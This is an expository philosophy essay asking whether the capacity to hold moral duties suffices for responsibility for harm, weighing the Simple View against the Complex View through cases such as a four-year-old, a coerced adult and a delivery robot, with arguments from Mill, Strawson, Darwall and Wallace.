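# Whether responsibility for harm requires more than the capacity to hold duties

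## What do the Simple View and the Complex View say?

Moral philosophers call a being a moral agent when its actions can be morally right or wrong, and many add that such a being can be responsible for what it does. An ordinary adult has both features. She has moral duties, and if she breaks one and somebody gets hurt, other people may fairly blame her. A thunderstorm has neither feature. Philosophers disagree about whether the two have to go together. On the Simple View, whatever makes an agent able to hold duties also makes it able to be responsible for harm. On the Complex View, responsibility requires something more, so there could be agents who have duties and break them but are never to blame. Which view is right affects how to think about children, people with psychopathy, some animals, corporations and, more recently, machines.

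Suppose a man walking to the shops is knocked to the pavement and breaks his wrist. The cause might be a gust of wind, a four-year-old who deliberately rams him because he is standing where she wants to play, an adult who shoves him aside to catch a bus, or a wheeled grocery-delivery robot that drives into the back of his knees. Semler's (2025) doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, opens a chapter with a similar case, in which the moral verdict depends on whether a tornado or a human being knocked somebody over.

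The man is the same in every version. He is a moral patient, a being whom others can wrong and to whom they can owe duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines the standing of such a being as mattering, from the moral point of view, for its own sake. *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* quotes an example from the philosopher Mary Ann Warren, in which a friend looking after your house while you are on holiday sells your kitchen appliances and disappears. The friend has wronged you, but not the stove. Similarly, if the man gets up and kicks the robot, most people would say that any wrong is to the robot's owner. The two views disagree about doing wrong and answering for it, which is a separate question from whether others can wrong a thing.

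All four culprits caused the broken wrist. In everyday English, that is enough to call each of them responsible, just as extreme heat can be responsible for an engine failure (an example from Hieronymi 2019, in *Agency and Responsibility*). But something can cause harm without acting wrongly. Semler points out that when a pedestrian slips on a patch of ice, the injury is bad and we might well prefer a world without it, but the ice did nothing wrong. The wind did nothing wrong either, but the adult did, because he had a duty (a moral requirement that binds him whether or not he accepts it) to keep his hands off people in his way, and he broke it.

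The child and the robot are harder cases. Parents tell a four-year-old that ramming people is wrong, and they seem to mean it, yet hardly anyone would resent her for the hurt wrist as they would resent the man running for his bus. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* draws a stricter line, using the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The three-year-old caused the breakage but is not morally responsible for it, because she cannot yet make decisions based on moral principles and so is not a moral agent. Semler also excludes toddlers, on the ground that they lack moral concepts, but counts older children as capable of real wrongdoing. A four-year-old could fall on either side of Semler's line.

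The word "wrong" is ambiguous when applied to the robot. A malfunctioning computer does the wrong thing in the sense that it fails to do what it is for, but that doesn't make its action morally wrong. Even if the robot, like the wind, can't do moral wrong, somebody may still be responsible for the injured wrist, perhaps the firm that put the robot on the pavement.

So an agent can cause harm without acting wrongly, and can act wrongly without being responsible for the resulting harm. The Simple View and the Complex View disagree about whether there could be an agent that is able to act wrongly but can never be responsible for the harm it causes.

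### Duty looks forward, responsibility looks back

"Responsibility" is confusing partly because it is also an ordinary word for duty. In Hieronymi's example, "Feeding the dog is my responsibility" just means that feeding the dog is my job. This use is about something the speaker has yet to do, whereas "Who is responsible for this mess?" is about something somebody did. Responsibility for a past act can also create a duty. John made the mess, so it is now his responsibility, meaning that he has to clean it up. But Hieronymi notes that a child may be at fault for a mess because it was foreseeable, even though cleaning it up is more than anyone could ask of her.

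Here "duty" means the forward-looking requirement and "responsibility" means the backward-looking relation. Nobody disputes that an agent can have a duty today without being responsible for anything, since the time to keep or break the duty may not have come. The disputed cases are those where the agent has broken the duty and the harm has happened, but the agent is still not responsible for it.

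Harm adds a complication, because a broken wrist is an outcome of an act, and agents control their acts better than they control outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out a principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio that links responsibility for the two. If an agent is responsible for X, X causes Y, and the agent meets the relevant conditions of knowledge, then the agent is responsible for Y too. A person who causes an explosion by flipping a light switch may well not be responsible for it if they had no reason to expect it, because they don't meet those conditions. Some philosophers reject responsibility for outcomes altogether. Andrew Khoury thinks that people are blameworthy only for their "willings". A reader who agrees with him can substitute "the willing that led to the harm" for "the harm" throughout, and the dispute between the Simple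 and Complex Views will remain.

### Three senses of responsibility

The word "responsibility" has several backward-looking uses, and an agent might qualify for one but not the others. Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability in a 1996 paper, and David Shoemaker later added answerability. The man running for his bus illustrates all three.

His shove may show something about him, for example that he puts his own convenience above other people's safety. If so, it is attributable to him because it expresses what Watson called his "fundamental evaluative orientation", and we can think worse of him for it. We can also ask him why he did it. Answerability, in Shoemaker's scheme, concerns the judgments on which a person acted, meaning the reasons he took himself to have. Accountability goes further, because it involves demanding a certain regard from the man and responding with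 resentment, blame or a penalty when he fails to show it. Watson argued that accountability therefore raises a question of fairness that attributability does not. If someone's upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard to develop any respect for a standard, his violations of it may be entirely his own and reflect badly on him, but it may still be unfair to blame him fully for them.

From here on, "responsibility for harm" means accountability unless the text names another sense. The choice matters because someone could hold the Simple View about attributability and the Complex View about accountability. Semler thinks that some agents can do wrong without being accountable, but allows that the weaker kinds of responsibility might apply to them. Attributionists, such as T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, deny that accountability requires anything more than attributability. If they are right, considerations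 like the hard upbringing do not add a further condition on responsibility, and one of the more natural arguments for the Complex View fails.

The vocabulary is not stable across authors, unfortunately. Smith and Hieronymi use "answerability" for something nearer to the attributionist idea, and Derk Pereboom uses it for a kind of responsibility that survives even if nobody ever deserves blame. "Accountable" has wandered too. According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders allow that an artificial agent can be accountable for moral actions without being responsible for them, which in the terms used here would be close to a contradiction. (The paper itself rejects any such separation.)

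Accountability also includes two different things, fitting resentment and deserved sanction, which Hieronymi argues philosophers have been too quick to lump together. People decide to impose a fine, but they can't resent someone at will. Resentment is a response to the disregard that someone has shown, and in that respect being resented is more like having a hangover than like paying a fine. She adds that resentment is not a mere reflex like a flinch, since we can ask people to justify it. Because the two differ, an agent might be a fitting target of resentment under conditions too weak to make punishing it fair.

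### Excuses and exemptions

Suppose the adult in the street tripped and fell into the other man. The resentment should fade because he has an excuse, but we would still see him as the same kind of agent as the rest of us. If he pushes somebody on purpose tomorrow, he will be to blame. An excuse is a fact about one occasion, such as accident, ignorance or coercion, that removes responsibility from an agent who can normally bear it.

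The child's case is different because she is four, not because of any detail of this collision. She has an exemption, a fact about the agent herself that takes her out of the class of those who can be responsible. P. F. Strawson drew the contrast between excuses and exemptions in his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", and Watson gave them those names in 1987. Strawson thought that we drop the attitudes of ordinary dealings between people, such as resentment and gratitude, toward an exempt agent and take up an objective attitude, in which we see her as someone to manage, treat or train.

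Strawson's list is looser than this. Hieronymi finds three kinds of case in it: people under extreme or unusual strain, people whose immaturity or illness makes them incapable of ordinary relationships, and people we choose to keep at a distance because dealing with them is exhausting. Only the second is a clear case of exemption in the sense relevant here. People we find exhausting are still fully capable of being to blame, and a person under great strain usually looks more like someone with an excuse, unless the strain has disabled him for a time.

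The Simple and Complex Views address which kinds of individual can be responsible for anything at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explicitly distinguishes this standing capacity from responsibility for a particular act or event. There is a large literature on when it is appropriate to hold people responsible for what they do but, as Nailer (2022) complains in *Moral Agency*, comparatively little on which kinds of individual qualify.

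The two views also differ over exemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an exempt agent as one from whom "better behavior cannot reasonably be demanded". If no one can reasonably demand that the child behave better, it is unclear in what sense she had a duty to behave better. On this strict reading, exemption from responsibility would bring exemption from duty, as someone who holds the Simple View should expect. A defender of the Complex View has to separate the two by saying that a duty can bind an agent even when it would be pointless or unfair to hold the agent to it.

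### The two views stated

The term "moral agent" has too many meanings to be convenient for stating these views. Semler counts eight in the literature, among them having moral obligations, being open to praise and blame, and acting competently in moral matters. Some authors include responsibility in the definition. *Moral zombies*, an article arguing that algorithms are not moral agents, endorses Watson's account, on which moral agents are by definition both self-governing and accountable. Such a definition makes it trivially true that every moral agent can be responsible, but it leaves open whether some beings have duties without being moral agents in that sense.

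So it is better to speak of two capacities. Let C be whatever an agent must be able to do or grasp for moral duties to bind it. Then:

> Simple View: an agent can hold duties if and only if it has C, and it can be responsible for harm if and only if it has C.

> On the Complex View, an agent can hold duties if and only if it has C, and can be responsible for harm if and only if it has both C and F, where F is a further condition that having C does not guarantee.

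F can stand for one condition or several. The names are only labels. The Simple View here is unrelated to the thesis of the same name in the philosophy of action, which is about whether doing something intentionally requires intending to do it.

Writers often state something very like the Simple View in passing, as if it were obvious. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral agents* (1998) describes moral agents as subject to duties and obligations "and, therefore, to moral praise and blame". The Simple View is this inference from having duties to being open to praise and blame. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* comes close to it too. To be morally responsible for an action, according to the paper, one must have caused it, be a moral agent (a being to whom we would ascribe duties), and have had a duty that bears on the act. The capacity to have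 duties is the only general requirement on the agent here, though the paper presents the three conditions as necessary and does not claim that they are sufficient. Semler develops a Complex View by distinguishing agents whose acts can be wrong from agents who can also be accountable for them.

Other remarks in the literature are compatible with either view. Oliver (2018), in *Liability and Culpability*, writes that the capacities to make morally significant choices, to bear duties and to respond to moral reasons may give people special protections, and that they also expose people to becoming culpable. Proponents of the two views disagree about whether an agent able to bear duties must already meet the other requirements for culpability.

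Neither statement defines C. It might be thin, perhaps no more than the ability to act on purpose and to grasp that some acts are wrong, or thick, including the ability to weigh moral reasons and act on them in a wide range of situations. The principle that "ought implies can" would make the ability to comply with a duty part of C, but Hieronymi doubts the principle. People often reach adulthood selfish or ruthless, without the capacities they would need to satisfy moral demands, and she thinks the demands still apply to them.

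Because C is open in this way, a defender of the Simple View has two possible replies to any awkward case. In the case of the four-year-old, the defender can say that C is thick and she lacks it, so she had no duty to leave the man alone and did nothing wrong. Or the defender can say that C is thin and she has it, so she did wrong and is open to some blame, perhaps very little. The Simple View rules out the judgment most people reach for first, that she did wrong but blame is out of place because of the kind of agent she is. *Letting Animals Off the Hook* argues that philosophers who believe some animals act for moral reasons without being responsible face the same choice. Unless they can draw much finer distinctions, the paper argues, the animals turn out to be either less moral or more responsible than those philosophers want.

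It follows that two people could agree completely about who is responsible and still hold different views. One might include a thick capacity in C, which gives a Simple View. The other might split that capacity, keeping the thin part in C and calling the remainder F, which gives a Complex View with the same list of blameworthy agents. They would then disagree about whether agents who have the thin part but lack the remainder have duties. Whether a child, or a person with psychopathy, has *wronged* the man on the pavement is a substantive question, and he might care about the answer even after accepting that no one is to blame.

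On both views, only agents who can hold duties can be responsible. A third option is that an agent can be responsible for harm even though no duty could ever have bound it. Semler rejects this option, reasoning that nobody can be responsible for a wrong without having committed it. Some cases seem to be exceptions, such as a supervisor who is responsible for what a subordinate did, or a person who accepted responsibility in advance by taking on a role. But Semler points out that the supervisor can herself act rightly or wrongly, so she is not an example of responsibility without the capacity for duty. Some do defend the third option for groups, and it comes up again in the discussion of corporations.

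### What would refute the Simple View

Semler describes Kanav, who steals a coworker's dog under coercion. It would be reasonable not to hold him responsible, but Semler says it would be unreasonable to stop regarding the theft as wrong. One might reply that if the threat was terrible enough, taking the dog was permissible, so there is no wrong to excuse. But if the threat was milder, Kanav had a duty, broke it, and is not responsible for the breach.

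Kanav's case is not a counterexample to the Simple View. The view concerns what he is able to be responsible for, given the sort of agent he is, and he is a normal adult who would be to blame if he harmed another dog without being coerced. He can have the capacity to be responsible and still not be responsible on one afternoon, just as someone who can swim may fail to swim while tied to a chair. The case is also consistent with the Complex View, on which Kanav has both C and F but is not responsible this time because he was coerced. Both views allow for excuses. Semler goes on to argue from cases like Kanav's that there could be agents who can do wrong but can never be responsible. That is a further step, because the fact that an agent sometimes does wrong without being responsible does not imply that some agent could do so every time.

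One clear case of an agent that has duties but cannot be responsible for harm would refute the Simple View, which says that every agent with the capacity to hold duties (C) can be responsible. The Complex View is harder to refute. If a proposed example fails, for instance because people with psychopathy can be responsible after all, defenders of the view can look for another.

"Can hold duties" and "can be responsible" have to refer to the capacities an agent has now, not those it may acquire. The four-year-old will probably grow into an adult who can answer for what she does. But if she already has duties and cannot yet be responsible, she is a counterexample to the Simple View, just as an agent who never develops would be.

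An agent with C and without F would refute the Simple View even if no such agent exists, as long as one could. The Simple View says that the capacity to hold duties is the same thing as the capacity to be responsible. A weaker claim is that the two always occur together. In a stock example from logic, every creature with a heart also happens to have kidneys, but having a heart is not the same thing as having kidneys. Similarly, humans might happen to develop C and F at about the same age, so that every actual agent had both or neither, and the Complex View would still be true. Refuting the weaker claim would take an actual agent with C and without F. This is why philosophers on both sides argue from characters in novels and from machines that nobody has built.

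Ordinary adults have both capacities and gusts of wind have neither, but these cases do little to support the Simple View because they fit either view. Even if it were impossible to have one capacity without the other, that would not quite show that a single capacity grounds both duty and responsibility. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, yet a side is not an angle, and it takes a proof to show why they match. Someone could believe that duty and responsibility rest on different capacities that are inseparable in the same way. As defined, the Simple View includes this position, since having C would always suffice, but its defenders would still need to explain why the two capacities always occur together. The stronger claim that a single capacity grounds both would explain the match, provided its defenders can say what it is about being bound by a duty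 that already makes an agent fit to answer for breaking it.

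## Why would the capacity to hold duties be enough for responsibility?

Philosophers have given two reasons for thinking that any agent who can have duties can also be to blame for breaking them. Some appeal to the meaning of "wrong". If calling the shove in the street wrong implies that others may call the man to account for it, then it makes no sense to speak of an agent who does wrong but whom nobody could ever call to account. Others argue that an agent has a duty only if it can recognise the duty and act on it, and that any agent with this power is a fair target of blame. The first argument would show that the capacity to hold duties is enough for responsibility, but not what that capacity is. The second includes an account of the capacity, though it has more steps that could fail.

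### What "wrong" means

The conceptual argument goes back at least to the fifth chapter of John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861), where Mill asked what separates justice from expediency. From the history of the word, he concluded that the idea of justice still carries some idea of a law backed by a penalty. But he noticed that this doesn't distinguish justice, because we associate wrongs of every kind with punishment. In his view, we don't call an act wrong unless we think the agent ought to suffer for it somehow, whether through the law, other people's bad opinion or a guilty conscience. He described a duty as something that others may exact from a person, "as one exacts a debt".

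Mill allows that it may be unwise to enforce a duty, but he holds that the person who owes it would have no right to complain if somebody did. He contrasts duties with things that we would like people to do and might admire them for doing, such as lending a neighbour the car for a week. We may think less of someone who refuses, but we don't blame him, because we don't think he was bound to agree. By this test, to say that the four-year-old did wrong when she rammed the man is to say that she would have no right to complain if somebody made her pay for it. Anyone who thinks she might have a right to complain should also doubt that she did wrong.

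Taken literally, Mill's claim is too strong, because people sometimes have a good excuse for doing wrong, and then we don't think they ought to suffer for it. It is also unclear how much responsibility his test involves, since a utilitarian may think we ought to punish someone simply because it will do some good, and scolding a dog can do good too.

Stephen Darwall has developed a version that avoids both problems. *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall 2007) summarises the argument of his 2006 book, *The Second-Person Standpoint*. If somebody is standing on your foot, you could get him to see that you are in pain and hope that he sympathises. He would then have a reason to move, but anyone else who could relieve the pain would also have a reason to do so, and a whimper might work as well as a request. You could instead demand that he get off, which gives him a reason that depends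 on your authority to make the demand. If he accepts that authority, he must also accept that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays. Darwall calls such a reason second-personal, because it would not exist unless people had the authority to make claims on one another and hold one another to account.

A scrupulous man might never step on anyone's foot and treat the norm against it as outweighing everything else, but deny that anybody, even God, has the standing to demand that he follow it. Darwall thinks this man cannot consistently believe he is morally obligated to avoid people's feet. He is treating the norm more like a rule of logic. Reason requires us not to believe contradictions, but in most contexts nobody has the standing to demand consistency from us. Moral requirements are different because other people may insist that we follow them. Darwall concludes that it is "conceptually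 impossible" for someone to be morally obligated to do something without being responsible to anyone for doing it.

"Responsible for doing it" could just mean that doing it is your job, in which case the conclusion would be trivial. But Darwall (2017), in *What Are Moral Reasons?*, makes it clear that he has blame in mind. His principle is roughly this:

> Necessarily, an act is wrong if and only if acts of its kind would be blameworthy when the agent has no adequate excuse.

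The clause about excuses fixes the first problem with Mill's version. A person who does wrong with a good excuse is not blameworthy, but acts of that kind would be blameworthy without one. Darwall also means more by blame than a penalty that does some good. He thinks that to blame someone is to demand that they take responsibility for what they did, and that feeling guilty is a way of making that demand of oneself. For him, usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for holding someone responsible.

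Darwall's main argument for the principle concerns two people who agree about moral reasons but disagree about what is wrong. One is an act consequentialist, who thinks it is always wrong to do less than the most good you can. The other follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who held that people may sometimes decline to do the most good when it would require a very large personal sacrifice. Suppose you could do the most good by giving away your savings. Both agree that moral reasons most favour giving them away, but only the consequentialist thinks you would do wrong by keeping them. So "wrong" must mean more than "against the balance of moral reasons". Darwall suggests that the two disagree about whether you would be to blame for keeping the money if you had no excuse.

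The example shows that wrongness is more than going against the balance of reasons, but it is less clear that the missing element is blame. The two people may disagree only about whether giving the money away is optional, which they could do without considering how anyone should react. A defender of the Complex View can say that whether morality requires an act is a separate question from whether anyone has the standing to hold this particular agent to it. Darwall would answer that a requirement nobody may insist on is too much like a rule of logic to be a moral duty. But his scrupulous man is a competent adult, and other people may hold him to account whatever he believes about their standing. The example therefore shows what someone has to accept to think of himself as having a duty, but not that an agent who is *unable* to answer for its conduct has no duties.

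Other philosophers share Darwall's view. He quotes John Skorupski, who holds that calling an act morally wrong amounts to blaming the agent, and Allan Gibbard, who holds that an act is wrong if and only if it makes sense for the agent to feel guilty and for others to be angry. Himma claims more generally, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, that anything subject to moral standards is accountable for its behaviour under them. He regards this as a comparatively uncontroversial point about the concept of moral agency. In support, he quotes one encyclopedia that describes moral agents as those "expected to meet the demands of morality" and another that describes them as open to ascriptions of responsibility. But the first description is about duty and the second is about responsibility, so assuming that they pick out the same agents means assuming the Simple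 View.

Himma also moves quickly from the idea that moral standards should guide an agent's behaviour to the idea that we should evaluate the behaviour by them, and then to the idea that the agent is accountable for it. Darwall's remarks about logic are a reason to be careful about the last step. We often evaluate people's reasoning by logical standards, but on Darwall's view that does not usually make them accountable to us for it.

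### The Responsibility First View

Some philosophers think we lack good evidence that anyone is morally responsible, because responsibility may require a kind of free will that we can't show anyone has. They conclude that we ought to suspend belief in moral responsibility. In *Responsibility First*, Bernáth and Paár (2022) find this "ought" suspect, because if only responsible agents have obligations, then anyone who says we are obligated to suspend the belief assumes the responsibility she wants us to doubt.

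Bernáth and Paár don't think this quick reply succeeds. The obligation to follow the evidence might not be a moral one, so it might bind people who are not morally responsible. An opponent might also have a conception of *moral* obligation that leaves responsibility out. If our obligation is simply to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering, it could hold even if no one is ever to blame for anything. They cite several philosophers here, including Derk Pereboom and Bruce Waller. Someone with this conception doesn't seem to contradict himself, which counts against treating the link between duty and responsibility as true by definition. But Bernáth and Paár also say that nearly everyone finds the link obvious, and they cite Waller as noting this even though he rejects the link. So the ordinary idea of moral duty may well include accountability, even if a coherent alternative does not.

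To get around these difficulties, Bernáth and Paár adopt the Responsibility First View, a conception of morality that combines two theses. One is the Moral Primacy Thesis, according to which only moral obligations are serious in their own right. They define a serious obligation as one that the agent should try with all her strength not to violate, and whose violation should cause her remorse. In an example they borrow from Wittgenstein, a man who is told that he plays tennis badly can acceptably reply that he doesn't want to play any better, but a man who is told that he has behaved like a beast can't acceptably reply that he doesn't want to behave any better. Other obligations, such as those of prudence or law, are serious only when they connect in the right way with a moral one.

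According to the Responsibility Identity Thesis, the strongest form of the Simple View, being morally responsible is the same property as meeting all the conditions for having moral obligations. The thesis therefore rules out the possibility that duty and responsibility rest on two separate capacities that always occur together.

They give surprisingly little argument for equating the capacity to hold duties with responsibility. They point out that an agent must meet some conditions to have moral obligations, since it would be absurd to ascribe obligations to something that can't act. "Morally responsible agents" is then the obvious name for those that meet all the conditions, but calling them this does not make it fair to blame them. Their definition of a serious obligation provides a more substantial connection because it includes remorse. If everyone who breaks a moral duty should feel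 remorse, then everyone who can have such duties is open to at least one of Mill's penalties, the reproach of conscience. A defender of the Complex View will reject this definition and say that remorse is appropriate for only some agents with moral duties.

Bernáth and Paár use the view to answer the philosophers who recommend suspending belief. Someone who holds it can reason that if I am not morally responsible, I have no moral obligations, and so no serious obligation to suspend belief. If I do have such an obligation, I must be morally responsible. Either way, I can rationally go on believing in responsibility. They conclude only that this is rational for a person who rationally holds the Responsibility First View. They think considerable arguments favour that view, and they count Kant among its supporters and Bernard Williams among its critics, but they don't claim to have proved it.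 They therefore defend believing in responsibility on the basis of something like the Simple View, and showing that the Simple View is true would take other arguments. Their reasoning also applies, in the first place, only to the person doing it. She can extend the conclusion to other people if she has reason to think they resemble her in the relevant respects, but she would need to know which respects are relevant, and people disagree about that in the case of a four-year-old.

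### From Strawson to Wallace

The argument from an agent's powers starts with an account of blame. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) observes that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he does it out of contempt, but the contempt will make me resent him in a way that the accident won't. Strawson calls resentment a reactive attitude, meaning a response to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in their actions. Other reactive attitudes include gratitude, forgiveness, indignation when someone treats a third person badly, and guilt when we have treated someone badly ourselves.

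Strawson thinks that all these attitudes rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of regard. He says, "The making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes." If so, to hold someone to a moral demand just is to be disposed to resent or condemn him for flouting it. Strawson exempts some people, such as someone living in an insane delusion or someone with no moral sense at all. Insofar as we see a person that way, he says, we don't see him as subject to demands in the way we have in mind when we speak of moral obligation. We therefore stop treating him as having duties for the same reason that we stop treating him as responsible.

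This describes how we regard people, but not what someone must be able to do to deserve being regarded that way. R. Jay Wallace addresses that question in his 1994 book *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments*. According to First Things' *Feeling Good*, a review of the book, Wallace starts from the stance of the person who judges, asking what it is to hold someone responsible and then when it would be fair to do so. Like Strawson, he connects holding people responsible with resentment, indignation and guilt. He argues that holding people responsible is fair when they have what he calls powers of reflective self-control, meaning they can grasp and apply moral reasons and control their behaviour in the light of them.

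These are general powers, and people can have them without always using them. Garrath Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, explains that on Wallace's view most adults sometimes fail to act as morality requires, but still have the ability to do so as long as they regularly act well. Similarly, someone who speaks French does not lose the ability whenever he makes a mistake or says nothing.

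If we add a claim about duties, Wallace's account gives us an argument for the Simple View:

1. A moral duty binds an agent only if the agent can be guided by it.
2. An agent can be guided by a moral duty only if it has the power to grasp moral reasons and to control its behaviour in the light of them.
3. It is fair to blame any agent with this power for breaking a duty, unless the agent has an excuse.
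4. Therefore, any agent that a moral duty can bind can also be responsible for breaking it.

The conclusion follows from the three premises. If they are true, the same ability that lets an agent have duties also makes it fair to blame the agent for breaking them.

### Which "can" does "ought" imply?

Premise 1 resembles the principle that "ought" implies "can", but it is stronger. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends a version of the principle on which an agent has an obligation at a given time to do only what she has both the ability and the opportunity to do at that time. He reasons that obligations correspond to reasons for action, reasons for action to potential actions, and potential actions to ability plus opportunity. On this version, you have no obligation to swim out to a drowning man if you can't swim, or if you swim well but are fifty miles inland. Vranas (2018),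 in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, adds that both obligations and abilities are relative to times. For example, you might have no obligation in the morning to run in tomorrow's marathon, but have one in the afternoon because you promised at lunch to run.

In its usual sense, "ought implies can" requires only that the agent have the ability and opportunity to do the act, whatever her reason for doing it. The man running for his bus could have kept his hands to himself out of respect for other people, but also out of fear, or because he was carrying shopping. The delivery robot presumably could have stopped before it hit anyone's knees. If ability and opportunity were all that a duty required, the robot would have duties, and so would a well-trained dog, but very few people would infer that we may fairly resent them. So the principle doesn't support the claim that only an agent who grasps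 moral reasons can have duties. The argument needs a stronger principle, that an agent has a duty only if it can do the act *because* duty requires it.

Darwall offers one reason to accept the stronger principle. If you demand that I get off your foot, and hold me answerable for doing so, you assume that I can see the reason for myself, at least once you point it out. By contrast, you can believe that it would be good for me to take my medicine without assuming that I could ever understand why. Similarly, Darwall argues that a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups presupposes that he can recognise her authority and comply for that reason. She wouldn't need to presuppose this if she just threatened him. If she blames him for disobeying the order, she also presupposes that he could come to see that he is to blame.

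If moral duties are demands of this kind, they can bind only agents who can recognise them. But whether duties *are* such demands was the question in the conceptual argument. Someone who rejected that argument could accept everything Darwall says about the sergeant and conclude only that making demands of an agent who can't recognise them is useless. So this defence of premise 1 is not independent of the conceptual argument, and an objection to one may well count against both.

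Some philosophers defend it differently. They hold that obligations must be able to guide action, and infer that we must be able to act for the very reasons that give us the obligations. Jonathan Way and Daniel Whiting, in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, distinguish different readings of this idea and reject one of them. They are asking whether facts that a person doesn't know can affect what she ought to do. The Simple View instead needs a requirement on the kind of agent she is, namely that she is capable of responding to moral reasons, even if she doesn't have all the facts on this occasion.

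Perhaps the best case for premise 1 is that it lets us distinguish an agent who has a duty from one whom others merely have reason to steer. If an animal stays off the neighbour's lawn only because its owner has put up a fence, it seems more natural to say that the owner has a duty to keep the animal off than that the animal has a duty to stay off. A man who keeps his hands to himself purely out of fear isn't guided by his duty either, yet he fulfils it, since duties usually require acts and not motives. But unlike the animal, he could have been guided by his duty if he had not been afraid.

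Those who reject premise 1 can reply that an agent who cannot follow a duty still has it, and that the inability only makes it unfair to blame the agent. The standard arguments for "ought implies can" do not settle this. Darren Bradley (2024) remarks that there are surprisingly few of them, and one he discusses rests on the intuition that inability is an excuse. If an excuse removes blame but leaves the act wrong, as Darwall thinks, then this intuition is compatible with having a duty one cannot fulfil.

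### Does one power do both jobs?

Even if duties bind only agents who can be guided by them, it is not obvious how much an agent must understand to be guided. Himma lists four parts of knowing right from wrong: having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles such as the one against intentionally harming people, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. A person could do all of this and still not understand why it matters if someone gets hurt.

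A visitor to a temple that forbids shoes can be guided by the rule, taking off her shoes because she knows it applies to her, without knowing what it is for. We can imagine an agent who relates to the whole of morality in this way. He knows that shoving people is against the rules and can refrain for that reason, but he cannot see anything in a broken wrist that would justify such a rule. If knowing that an act is forbidden is enough to "grasp moral reasons", this agent grasps them and premise 2 is plausible. But premise 3 becomes much less plausible, because it is not clear that we may fairly resent someone for disregarding an interest whose importance he cannot see. If the agent must also understand why the act is forbidden, premise 3 is more plausible, but premise 2 is doubtful, since he could be guided by the duty without that understanding. The argument works only if "grasp moral reasons"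 means the same thing in both premises.

This seems to be the most serious difficulty for the argument. To answer it, a defender of the Simple View would have to show that following a moral rule without seeing its point is not being guided by a moral duty. She might say that the temple visitor is guided by a custom, and that a moral duty differs from a custom because one sees other people's interests as a reason to act. That is a reasonable position, but it makes the capacity to hold duties very demanding, and some agents who most of us would say acted wrongly may turn out to lack it.

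The power of control raises a similar question. A person with a compulsion to steal may know that stealing is wrong and yet be unable to stop. According to Williams, Wallace treats compulsion as a reason for exemption. Premises 1 and 2 go further and imply that this person has no duty to leave other people's things alone, at least while the compulsion completely defeats her control. That sounds odd, but less so given Williams's observation that we don't blame people for having such disorders but do expect them to recognise the problem and perhaps to accept help. So a defender of the Simple View can say that the person with the compulsion has a duty to seek help, which she can follow, and that we may fairly blame her if she doesn't.

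The powers also come in degrees. Someone might have enough self-control to have a duty but not enough for it to be fair to blame him when he fails. Responsibility would then require more of the same kind of power that duty requires, which is all the Complex View needs. Wallace does not rule this out. Williams quotes him as conceding that he "largely takes for granted the notion of a general power". Williams adds that if moral ability were like muscular strength, we should probably conclude that some people are weaker however hard they train, and we would again have to worry about whether it is fair to blame them.

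Some philosophers who think that determinism is incompatible with responsibility reject premise 3 for a different reason. They argue that if causes beyond a person's control settled that he would not use his general power today, the fact that he often uses it on other days does not help to show that he is responsible. Wallace replies that we exempt people because something has impaired their power to govern themselves by reasons, and that determinism does not imply that everyone has such an impairment. Williams suspects that this reply may look like stubbornness.

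But even if the objection from determinism succeeds, it may not help the Complex View. It would favour that view only if determinism removed responsibility and left unfulfilled duties in place. Vranas's version of "ought implies can" says that a person is obligated to do something only if he has both the ability and the opportunity to do it at the time of the obligation. If determinism meant that no one could ever do anything other than what he does, then nobody who failed to do an act would have been obligated to do it, and determinism would remove unfulfilled duties along with blame.

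Philosophers also disagree about whether fairness is the right test. If Hieronymi is right to separate resentment from sanctions, a defender of the Simple View would have to show that resentment is *fitting* toward any agent with the relevant powers. This might be easier, since an agent that understands what it owes to other people and knowingly ignores it shows them disregard.

Williams also raises the possibility that our moral abilities depend partly on other people's readiness to hold us responsible. Many people behave decently only as long as the institutions around them reward decency, and some join in atrocities when those institutions collapse. If other people's readiness to blame us helps create and maintain these abilities, Wallace cannot treat them as an entirely independent justification for blame. Moral ability and responsibility would still be connected, but in a different way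 from the numbered argument.

### Excused and exempt wrongdoers

An obvious objection to both arguments is that people often do wrong without being to blame. Kanav, who stole his coworker's dog under threat, may be one of them.

Defenders of the Simple View can reply that an excuse presupposes an agent whom others could have blamed, which is why nobody makes excuses for the wind. Strawson points out that when we say "he was pushed" or "he didn't know", we still treat the person as a fully responsible agent, though not as fully responsible for this injury. Darwall's principle allows for such cases in its clause about excuses.

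Some apparent cases of blameless wrongdoing may involve no wrong at all. Strawson says that in such cases the injury is consistent with the agent having shown all the regard we demand of him. Williams illustrates Wallace's account of excuses with someone who drops a valuable vase because that was the only way to stop a fainting man from cracking his skull on the fireplace. It seems better to say that this person did nothing wrong than that he did wrong and has an excuse.

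So the reply deals with excused wrongdoers, but it does not show that every blameless wrongdoer has an excuse in this sense. An excuse presupposes an agent who could have been to blame, and some wrongdoers might be blameless because they are exempt, which means they could never be to blame for anything.

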